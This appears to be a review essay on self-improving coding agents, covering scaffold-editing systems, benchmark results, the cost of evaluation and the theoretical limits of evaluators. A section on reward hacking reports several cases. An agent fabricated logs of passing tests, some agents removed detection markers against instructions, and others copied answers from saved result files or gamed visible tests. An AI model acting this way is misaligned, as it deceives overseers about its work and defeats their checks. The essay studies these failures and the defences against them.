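Building only on the best version can leave an agent stuck, because a useful change may make the agent worse at first. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) addresses this with a system that archives every variant that can still edit code and builds new versions from older ones as well. The system uses benchmark tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs.

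In each round the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, though weak agents can also be picked. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. The most promising agents on SWE-bench then attempt another 140.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20.0%. In a separate run, agents that used o3-mini to solve tasks went from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. These scores are low by late-2026 standards, but the experiments that removed parts of the system are still informative. On the smaller task sets used during the search, they came out as follows:

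| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent, as SICA does | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Seed agent writes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row shows how much damage bad edits can do. Only about half of the agents in the full system's run could still edit code, and without an archive, a poor agent that can still edit code becomes the ancestor of every later agent. Letting weaker agents have descendants also seems to help, since two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents.

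The comparison most relevant to recursive improvement is with the version in which the seed agent writes all the edits. That version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, against 30 for the full system, so most of the gain didn't require an improver that gets better. The other 11 points may have come from better improvers. The gap on Polyglot was similar, and it is hard to explain by luck alone, because three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

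Some of the edits also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the seed scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The gains were much weaker on Polyglot, although Zhang and colleagues saw those results as further evidence of generality. When they replaced o3-mini with either Claude model, the evolved scaffold beat the seed by little more than one point.

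### Comparing failures

Several systems from 2026 change what the improver learns from. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), earlier systems of this kind based each edit on a single failed attempt and used the archive only as a leaderboard. The paper's system also lets the improver compare one agent's attempts at two different tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches.

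Comparison should make it easier to find the fault. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An improver that knows only about this failure and picks a part at random will find the fault one time in five. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues write the probability that an edit fixes something as

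p = s × (share of suspected parts that are really faulty)

where *s* is the chance of a successful repair once the improver has found a faulty part. In their simplified model, they prove that both kinds of comparison raise *p*, as long as the comparison is sound.

In the test, the system used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and was allowed 24 edits and 200 task attempts. Its score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system without the comparisons, reached 77.9% from the same start. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the new system's score rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and it solved three more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

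Removing the comparison between agents lowered the system's Polyglot score to 74.6%. The rival scored 77.9%, even though it compared neither agents nor tasks and the reduced system still compared tasks. Gaps of a few points in these tests therefore don't mean much, but the full system's 15-point advantage probably does. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot also raised the same model's score on a set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 16.7% to 26.7% without further edits.

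### Improving without test scores

Ren and colleagues removed the scoring step from the search in ELITE, their system for improving coding agents. In each round, the model proposes seven improvements and builds each one in a separate copy of the current agent. It then reads all seven implementations, identifies which ones fit together, overlap or conflict, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. Automatic checks confirm that the code runs and the tools respond, but the researchers only test whether the agent has become better at fixing bugs after the search is over.

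ELITE raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on 60 SWE-Bench Pro tasks from 60.0% to 85.6%, averaged over three runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine started from the same seed scaffold and reached 86.7% using test scores, but it cost more than five times as much. ELITE's agents did better on benchmarks that none of the systems had used in the search. They gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents lost 0.7.

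The model's surprisingly large improvement to the scaffold just from reading code may be partly because the seed was easy to improve. For one run, Ren and colleagues separately scored the seven edits from the first successful round. Six raised the score by 17 to 23 points each, and the seventh broke the agent almost completely. The combined version scored 81.7%, and four more accepted updates added only five points in total. Measured in percentage points, the gain factor was far below 1.

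A run with Claude Opus 5.5 that started from a different seed, the human-written mini-swe-agent, didn't follow this pattern. Its score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six.

Without the checks on whether the code runs, the average final score was 59.4%, so ten rounds of self-editing did not improve it. ELITE can work without test scores, but it still needs an evaluator that rejects broken programs.

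### Editing in the course of ordinary work

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes its own code while people use it, whereas the other systems improve in dedicated runs on benchmark tasks. The longest-running public copy, Hope, talks to people on Discord, by email and through five other channels. Users can point out faults, but the agent decides which changes to make. Other model calls review each edit and recently blocked 63.5% of attempts. Between February and August 2026, Hope made 1,085 changes to itself.

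A frozen copy of Ouroboros, which could not edit itself during the test, scored 86.97% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Claude Opus 5, or 86.74% after an audit removed one success that came from a shortcut. The best competitor on the leaderboard scored 83.8%, but it used a different model, and the paper gives no score for Ouroboros before it began editing itself. The result shows that a scaffold that has edited itself can perform very well, but not how much the self-editing contributed.

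A comparison with OpenAI's Codex, a leading commercial agent, is more useful because both agents used the same model. On 655 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Ouroboros solved 58.2% with its self-edited scaffold and Codex solved 59.4%, which is statistically a tie.

The main results from 2026 are below. The rows aren't comparable with each other, since the models, tasks and seed scaffolds all differ.

| System | Model | Benchmark | Start | End |
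|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2, 89 tasks | 74.7% (leaderboard) | 76.4% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Ouroboros | Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | none given | 86.7% |
| ELITE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SWE-Bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 85.6% |
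| ELITE | Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-Bench Pro, 60 tasks | 71.7% | 83.3% |

### What the edits were, and whether they were new

Most of the successful edits are the kind of thing a programmer would do after watching the agent struggle for an afternoon.

| Problem | Edit | System |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can only view or replace whole files | View chosen lines; replace a chosen piece of text | Darwin Gödel Machine |
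| Agent gets one attempt at each task | Make several attempts, use the history of earlier ones, and let a model pick the best | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| Agent has trouble finding where code defines a name | Add a tool that analyses the code's structure | SICA |
| Commands fail silently, and long output causes a timeout | Report the exit code and read all the output | ELITE |
| Finished patches contain stray files | Review the patch before submitting it | ELITE |
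| Agent wastes turns exploring the machine | Describe the machine in the first prompt | Meta-Harness |
| Agent sometimes sends the same message twice | Block exact duplicates | Ouroboros |
| Reviews of its own code exceed what the model can read at once | Select the most connected files first | Ouroboros |

These small edits can make a visible difference. In one ELITE task, the new review step showed that the patch included three files left behind by a database, which added 15,710 lines in total. The agent deleted the files and left its actual code changes alone.

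ELITE's model also repaired faults in its own proposals. One proposed editing tool searched for similar text when it couldn't find an exact match, so a request to replace the missing name `timeout_s` changed `timeout_ms` instead. The combined version accepted a match only if the text was identical apart from spaces at the ends of lines.

Every edit in the table used a technique already known in software engineering. SWE-agent, a human-designed coding agent from 2024, showed files to the model a section at a time, and programs have reported exit codes for decades. The search was useful because it identified which known technique a particular scaffold lacked.

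STOP provides the best evidence of originality. Its GPT-4 model had training data only up to 2021, and Zelikman and colleagues found that it proposed some scaffolding techniques that researchers published later. These techniques drew on older methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad steps early on, but the model seems to have worked out for itself how to organize calls to a language model around them. Human researchers had also thought of these techniques by the time of the experiment.

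Meta-Harness found a more unusual combination for text classification. The scaffold prompts the model for a first guess, looks up five similar past examples with the guessed label and five with other labels, then prompts the model to reconsider. The lookup method is standard, but it is hard to say whether anyone had used it exactly this way before.

If self-editing mostly adds techniques that engineers already know, it should help weak scaffolds much more than strong ones. The results broadly fit this. ELITE gained 25.6 points starting from a seed with little more than a command line and a basic editor, while Meta-Harness added 1.7 points to a scaffold that engineers had already tuned for the same benchmark. The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it gives some reason to expect that an agent will find it harder to improve its scaffold once it matches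 those that engineers build.

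## How changes are judged, and what judging costs

A self-improvement loop can keep a better scaffold only if its evaluator rates it as better. The forum post *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022) describes a similar limit for a model that writes short stories, filters them and trains on the ones that pass. The filter's quality limits how good the stories can get, because once it rates every story equally, it can no longer select the better ones. A program that learns Go against an opponent who plays random moves has the same problem. It soon wins every game, and after that the results can't show whether it is improving.

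The blogger Gwern disputed this claim in a reply and thought it more useful to ask where new information comes from. Go programs became superhuman by playing against themselves, because the rules can generate new positions for as long as the computers run. A language model can't work out the gender of French nouns it has never seen, however often it filters its own French. A game also provides more information than its result. A program that loses every game to a superhuman opponent learns nothing from the scores, but it could learn a great deal from the opponent's moves.

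Gwern's point applies to scaffold editors, which can run code and see what happened. That is probably why full transcripts helped Meta-Harness so much more than scores did. But this information mainly improves the proposals, and the loop still has to choose among them. The rules of Go determine who won, but nobody has an equally reliable rule for deciding which of two coding agents is better.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) quantifies the limit on models that learn from their own selected answers. Its "generation–verification gap" is roughly how much a model's average answer improves when a verifier decides how much each answer counts. If the model is already right 99% of the time, the gap can be at most 0.01, and the remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle and caught only by a strong verifier. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier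 Gap* (2025), performance levels off at a limit that depends on how much better the model verifies than it solves, and a better verifier may raise that limit. Both papers study changes to model weights, but selection among scaffolds should face the same difficulty.

### When a test no longer separates candidates

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) ran a version of Meta-Harness that replaced the current scaffold only if a new one passed more of the last four tasks. At one point in a run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the current scaffold had passed all four, so no new version could beat it, but the system still used 603,841 tokens testing one. The perfect score was also very weak evidence that the scaffold was good, since an agent that passes two thirds of all tasks will pass four random ones about a fifth of the time.

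A harder or larger test set postpones this, but luck then becomes the main problem. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each task, and an edit raises the chance to 63%. If each version attempts 60 tasks, the better version will score no higher than the old one about 40% of the time. For a true gain of *d* to stand out from luck by two standard errors, each version has to attempt about

n = 8p(1 − p)/d²

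tasks, where *p* is the pass rate. That is about 530 tasks for a gain of six points, 2,100 for three points and 8,500 for one and a half. Fewer will do if both versions attempt the same tasks and most of those are reliably easy or reliably hard, but the basic relationship remains: halving the gain makes it four times as expensive to detect. Many of the experiments on scaffold editing used 60 tasks.

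So judging tends to get more expensive as a scaffold gets better, even if the improver still proposes good edits just as often.

### Higher scores without better agents

An evaluator can also distinguish clearly between candidates but score the wrong ones higher. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that unit tests had run and passed when none had run, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped build the system. The log became part of the agent's working text, and the agent later treated it as evidence that its code worked.

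The researchers then asked the system to fix this. They added markers to the output of real tool calls, wrote a function that used the markers to detect invented ones, and had the system optimize the resulting score. Many of its solutions addressed the problem, but some removed the markers, despite an instruction not to, and the function reported success. One of these got a perfect score. The researchers noticed because the archive records every change.

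The measurement failed, regardless of what went on inside the model, because the detector relied on markers that the agent could remove. An edit that deleted them by accident would have earned the same perfect score, and the loop would have been just as likely to keep it.

Other failures happen when the agent can read the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), agents in early benchmark runs found saved result files in their workspace and copied the expected answers from them. The researchers found out by luck, when the agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass. The same paper describes an agent whose score rose because its wording changed to suit the model that judged it, though the agent had become no more precise at finding defects.

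This doesn't seem to be rare. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) analysed thousands of attempts by agents to optimize code. The agents saw their results on one set of tests, while the researchers withheld a more realistic set. In 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors, and 46.8% of attempts at algorithm-contest problems, scores rose on the visible tests without any real gain. Those agents were improving other programs, but an agent that edits its own scaffold faces the same incentive, and any exploit it finds can stay in the scaffold.

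Sometimes the benchmark itself is insecure. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official tests ran in an environment the agent could modify, and the scoring program accepted whatever results they produced.

### Hidden scores

The usual remedy is to judge the agent by tests it can't see. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this very strictly. It gives a coding agent 12 or 24 hours to build another agent for one of five kinds of task, such as competition mathematics or repairing software. The builder can submit its work any number of times and learn how many practice tasks it passes. The answers and a separate set of test tasks are kept in another isolated environment, and the key that unlocks the test set arrives only after building ends.

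A model that audits the records flagged five runs for cheating, and none of the five had raised its test score. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex had three attempts at the mathematics task. The agent from the flagged run scored 1.7% on the hidden test, while the agents from the other two scored 25.0% and 38.3%. To check the auditor, Lu and colleagues withheld the credential that the new agent needed to call its model, which made it nearly impossible to succeed honestly. Seven of eight runs then broke the rules, and the auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small.

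Most self-improvement loops need a weaker kind of secrecy because they repeatedly use test results to choose between versions. In Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues' *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), each research agent gets a public score while it works on a task, but the system decides whether to keep the agent using a private grade on other data. Reward hacking on an unrelated kind of task fell from 55% to 32% during the run, though the loop did not select for this.

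Even private test scores become less reliable the more they are used to choose between versions. If 100 equally good versions of an agent each have a 60% chance of passing each of 60 tasks, the luckiest will typically score about 75%. The system would report a 15-point gain with no improvement, even if no version had seen the tests. The score used to choose a version therefore can't also be evidence that the version is better.

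*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by splitting its tasks into three sets. The improver sees results on the training tasks, results on the validation tasks determine which agents survive, and the test tasks are used only after the search ends. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models improve scaffolds, also runs its held-out tests only after the improver has settled on a final scaffold, and gives the improver no feedback from them.

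### What no evaluator can guarantee

Hidden tests make an evaluator harder to fool, but they can't make it perfect. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic evaluator that works for all possible programs and always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

The proof constructs a program that does the opposite of what the evaluator expects. Let a program's true score be 1 if it outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current agent *p* outputs 0. The evaluator V(p, q) returns 1 to accept a replacement *q* and 0 to reject it. Now let *q* be a program that runs the evaluator on itself and then outputs

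- 0 if V(p, q) = 1
- 1 if V(p, q) = 0

If the evaluator accepts *q*, then *q* outputs 0 and is not an improvement, but if the evaluator rejects *q*, then *q* outputs 1 and is an improvement. Such a program exists by Kleene's recursion theorem. Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the evaluator is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Secrecy doesn't help either, because such a program exists whether or not anyone knows how to write it.

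This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out a working loop. An evaluator can avoid accepting bad edits by rejecting whatever it can't check, and still accept many improvements. Guarantees are also possible if the system uses a limited test, such as one that runs for a fixed number of steps, and considers a finite list of proposals. It can then run every proposal on that test and pick one that scores higher.

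But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises every time and the true score falls every time. In a realistic version, each edit might help an agent with one more task in the test set and break two kinds of task outside it. After ten rounds, the agent would pass ten more tests and be worse overall. Each decision would be correct by the evaluator's standard, so to find the problem, someone would have to test the agent on tasks outside the set rather than check the decisions more carefully.

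### Evaluators that change along with the agent

If a fixed test stops being informative, one response is to improve the test along with the agent. Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine to do this. It is named after the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do too. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, the University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement of the work, Iacob argues that the scoring test limits how good a self-improving agent can become.

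The system divides its search into periods. During each period, a single fixed evaluator, itself an agent, grades all the task agents. Meanwhile, the system evolves rival evaluators and tests them on examples with trusted answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on these examples. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because a 70% from a lenient grader can't be fairly compared with a 60% from a strict one.

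The trusted examples stop the agents and evaluators from drifting off course together. If scores were exact, each new evaluator would have to do better on those examples than the one it replaced. If scores are estimates that may be off by up to η (eta), a new evaluator can be worse than the old one by at most 2η. For example, if each estimate is within three points of the true score, the new evaluator can be at most six points worse.

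On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the system added an evolving code reviewer to the benchmark's own tests. With GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, the resulting scaffold passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search without the reviewer and 68.8% for the model in a simple standard scaffold. On Polyglot the lead was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%, but the search also cost less.

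The method matters more for tasks that have no tests. Iacob and colleagues had agents write scientific papers and sent them to a panel of four AI reviewers. The panel accepted 21.8% of papers from the writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer and 38.8% from a Red Queen writer found with about the same amount of search. The best Red Queen writer reached 40.5%, after about five times as much search. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, which could have biased the result. Without that reviewer, the average is 25.7% for the fixed-reviewer writer and 43.7% for the best Red Queen writer, so the gain doesn't come only from that reviewer. However, no human read the papers, and the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the best writer's work.

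The experiment also showed that the reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search was biased toward AI-written papers, accepting them 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. To correct this, the system rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still agreed with the human decisions 80% of the time.

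Results on Olympiad-style proofs were weaker. The best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline 4.08. The human-designed pipeline also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

Human decisions on a fixed set of examples still determine which evaluator is better, so the system could run into the same problem when choosing between evaluators, once several do equally well on those examples. According to the Cambridge announcement, the work is preliminary, and longer searches are needed to see how far it scales.

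### Verifiers written by models

Most tasks in ordinary work have no test suite or labelled examples. In Veritas, a system by Zhang, Bai and colleagues, a coding agent writes a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The agent sees the task and its starting files but no solution, and it writes the verifier before any attempts exist.

Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent. The first is a header listing the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs, since an agent may say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't, and only the database would show the difference. The second is a library of 19,603 rules covering requirements that a task leaves unstated, such as asking a customer for confirmation before issuing a refund. The third is a set of nine principles for writing verifiers, which include checking results rather than methods and failing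 any attempt that only claims success.

The researchers compared the verifiers' decisions with official ones that they had first checked for errors. Their measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. If two judges agree 90% of the time and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.8. A missing decision counts as a wrong one. The model was GLM-5.2 throughout.

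| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Veritas leads everywhere by small margins, but with GPT-5.6 it did worse than OpenAI's own coding agent on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible. Its low absolute performance is a bigger concern, since on Terminal-Bench the verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by definition.

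A self-improvement loop might tolerate a verifier that rejects good work better than one that accepts bad work. If the verifier rejects good work at random, the system wastes tests but still tends to improve. If it rejects a particular kind of good work, for instance because it expects an exact file format, the loop will learn to produce that format. Official tests more often accept wrong solutions, which can lead to reward hacking. Zhang, Bai and colleagues haven't yet used their verifiers inside a self-improvement loop, so nobody knows which of these effects would dominate.

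### Selection without benchmark scores

ELITE, from Ren and colleagues, combines edits by reading their code. It is much cheaper to run because it doesn't test the edits on benchmarks. The table shows averages for runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, all from the same seed scaffold. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines used SWE-Bench Pro scores to guide their search, and none of the systems used the other two benchmarks for this.

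| | Seed | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts during search | – | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Tokens (millions) | – | 2,900 | 2,100 | 80 |
| Hours | – | 43.2 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Cost | – | $45 | $30 | $8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |

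The 800 or so attempts raised scores by one to three points on the benchmark they came from, with no gain elsewhere. Ren and colleagues also tried a version of ELITE that tested its seven proposals on SWE-Bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best one. It scored 91.7% on that benchmark but only 62.0% on Polyglot, slightly below the seed. That was a single run, but it fits the idea that selecting scaffolds by score partly tailors them to the benchmark used for selection.

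ELITE's evaluator is in effect the model's own reading of the code, so the model's weights now limit how well the system can judge changes. Because nothing in the loop measures performance, the system can't detect when it gets worse. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined afterwards, two of the accepted updates had lowered the score. Faults like those in the seed scaffold are visible in the code, but it is much less clear that a model could judge an edit by reading it when the effect depends on how another model responds to a slightly different prompt.

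The choice among these approaches seems to depend on what is scarce. Red Queen needs trusted examples but no test for the task itself, Veritas needs a task whose outcome a program can check, and ELITE needs neither but relies heavily on the model's judgement.

### The RSI Tax

In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang asked whether self-improvement pays for itself when an agent learns on the job. Their accounting is simple:

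N = N_task + N_RSI

N_task is the number of tokens the agent uses to do its tasks, including those it uses to read anything it has learned. N_RSI, the "RSI Tax", is the number it uses to try to improve itself, including attempts that don't improve it.

The agent works through a sequence of tasks. Each task is scored before the agent can learn from it, so the agent can't raise its score by practising on the same problem. The sequences are the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 105 software tasks from the SWE-Chain-Evo benchmark. The software tasks form seven chains of 15, and the agent starts each chain without what it learned from earlier ones. Running six methods with two models on all 194 tasks gives 2,328 scored results.

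All six methods start from the same scaffold and leave the model's weights unchanged. Static never learns. ReasoningBank saves strategies from past tasks and looks them up later. EvoSkill searches for reusable skills, while Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the scaffold. In Simple Reflection with Notes, the model reads excerpts from any recent failures after every four tasks and revises a note of at most 2,048 tokens, which goes into the prompt for later tasks. The model doesn't test the new note or compare it with alternatives.

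The table gives accuracy and total tokens in millions.

| Method | SWE-Chain-Evo, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | SWE-Chain-Evo, GPT-6 Luna | Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 43.8%, 488 | 38.1%, 180 | 69.7%, 186 | 66.3%, 79 |
| ReasoningBank | 40.0%, 521 | 37.1%, 191 | 69.7%, 199 | 67.4%, 85 |
| EvoSkill | 41.0%, 1,167 | 40.0%, 612 | 71.9%, 899 | 68.5%, 359 |
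| Meta-Harness | 45.7%, 977 | 40.0%, 496 | 77.5%, 763 | 65.2%, 318 |
| RRSI | 44.8%, 1,093 | 39.0%, 574 | 74.2%, 606 | 61.8%, 454 |
| Running note | 48.6%, 493 | 41.0%, 157 | 78.7%, 215 | 68.5%, 87 |

The note had the highest accuracy in three settings and tied with EvoSkill in the fourth. On average it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens than EvoSkill, Meta-Harness or RRSI. Compared with no learning, it raised accuracy by 4.7 points and used 3.6% more tokens.

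Most of the difference comes from judging changes. Re-running old tasks to test scaffolds or skills made up 74.8% of the RSI Tax for Meta-Harness, 78.1% for EvoSkill and 93.6% for RRSI. In the DeepSeek run on Terminal-Bench, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had and 182 million on the 89 tasks themselves. This is partly due to the experiment's design, which requires retesting whenever the set of test tasks changes. The original EvoSkill uses a fixed set, so it wouldn't have to repeat this work.

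Meta-Harness spent 53% of its RSI Tax on versions that no later task used. Not all of that is waste, because a search may have to test several bad edits to find a good one.

In the same DeepSeek run, the agent without learning solved 62 of the 89 tasks using 186 million tokens. Meta-Harness solved 69 using 763 million, or about 82 million extra tokens for each additional task. The note solved 70 using 215 million, or less than 4 million extra tokens for each additional task. The difference between 69 and 70 is meaningless, but Meta-Harness used about 3.5 times as many tokens as the note.

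The official tests were, in a sense, the note's evaluator. They showed which tasks the agent had failed, and the model learned from those failures without extra testing. In ordinary work, an agent often finishes a task without any reliable sign of whether it succeeded. The note and the other methods that learn from official results might then do much worse.

### Whether a longer run would pay

A sequence of 89 tasks is short, and a good scaffold can stay useful long after the search for it ends. Leaving out the RSI Tax, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the DeepSeek Terminal-Bench tasks, while the agent with the note used 214 million. Meta-Harness therefore saved about 0.34 million tokens per task, against an RSI Tax of 578 million. If it stopped searching after the 89 tasks and kept saving tokens at the same rate, its total, including the RSI Tax, would fall below the note's after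 about 1,700 tasks.

A company that runs an agent for thousands of customers could break even in a day, and could copy the improved scaffold to every customer for almost nothing. The estimate may also be too pessimistic about Meta-Harness, because it averages over all the scaffolds used during the run, and the final one may have been better than the early ones. But if the system kept searching at the same rate, it would never break even, because it used about 6.5 million tokens on improvement for every task, nearly 20 times what it saved.

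The results therefore provide little evidence about a large one-time search whose result is used on many tasks, and even less about whether a note can keep improving an agent over thousands of tasks. A note has a fixed length and can't add a tool or repair the control code, so it may well stop helping long before a scaffold search does.

The results also call for caution because the experiment covers two models and one ordering of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and Meta-Harness had only one round of search per update, with two or four recent tasks to test on. Tokens vary in price, too. About 98% of the RSI Tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input tokens, which providers usually charge less for than output, especially when the model has recently processed the same text.

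For self-bootstrapping, how the compute needed to find an improvement changes from one improvement to the next matters more. Reusing a scaffold many times spreads the compute spent on a past search over more uses, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next search. If each new gain is half the size of the last, detecting it by test scores takes about four times as many attempts, so an improver would have to get much better at proposing edits just to keep the compute needed for progress from rising.

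## Whether the improved system becomes a better improver

An agent that scores higher after editing its own scaffold has become better at its tasks, but recursive self-improvement requires it to become better at editing scaffolds too. *Darwin Gödel Machine* argues that self-improvement is itself a coding task, and that higher scores on coding benchmarks therefore also show a greater capacity for self-improvement.

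This is plausible, and it fits the experiment in which that system gained 11 points less when the seed agent wrote all the edits. But fixing a bug is a different task from improving an agent. A bug report describes the symptom, and tests show within minutes whether the fix works. An agent that edits a scaffold has to work out from many transcripts what is limiting another agent's performance, and the benefit of a good edit may appear only after several more edits.

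### Good scores and poor descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, checked how well an agent's score predicts the success of its descendants. Their system grows a tree of agents, in which each agent's children are modified copies that it wrote itself. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the system's central quantity is an agent's "clade metaproductivity", or CMP. This is the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

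CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], taken over all agents a′ in the clade of a

Here U(a′) is the share of tasks that a′ solves. An agent's CMP is unknown during the search, but afterward the best pass rate among its descendants approximates it. Wang and colleagues compared this approximation with the agent's own benchmark score, which SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use to choose which agent to edit next. They also compared it with an estimate of their own. The table shows the correlations, with more weight on agents that had more tests.

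| Predictor of the best descendant's score | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled results of the clade, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 0.29 means that an agent's score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's performance. The pooled estimate accounts for about 60% on the same benchmark, but its lead there depends on how the agents are weighted. When every agent is weighted equally, the three SWE-bench correlations are 0.44, 0.41 and 0.51.

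The estimate itself is very simple. It is the pass rate of the whole clade:

estimated CMP(a) = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passes 30 of its 50 tests and its descendants pass 100 of 250, while agent B passes 20 of 50 and its descendants pass 150 of 250. A has the higher score, but the estimate is 43% for A and 57% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually edit B. For the correlations in the table, Wang and colleagues left the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant out of the estimate, which would otherwise include the result it was meant to predict.

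These correlations depend on more than editing skill. Every agent in the tree descends from the seed, so the seed has the best possible record as an ancestor despite its low score. Older agents have also had more time to produce a good descendant. This would weaken the link between an agent's score and how well its descendants do, even if coding and editing were the same skill. Inheritance strengthens that link, since a good coder that edits badly can still pass most of its useful code on to its children. The safest conclusion is that a benchmark score is a poor guide to which agent to build on.

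Acting on that conclusion helped a little. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks agents by Thompson sampling, a partly random method that favours clades with high pass rates but sometimes chooses those with few tests. It decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on one more task, so it can quickly stop testing an agent that keeps failing. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA all started from the same seed, which solved 40.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and could make up to 800 task attempts. Their best agents reached 56.7%, 53.3% and 50.0% respectively, although SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts. On Polyglot, where the seed solved 20.3%, they reached 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could be luck. The difference in computing time was much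 larger. On SWE-bench the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, partly because the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs edits and tests in parallel.

The University of Cambridge paper *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains that the Red Queen Gödel Machine uses the same estimate to pick agents because some useful edits don't raise scores immediately.

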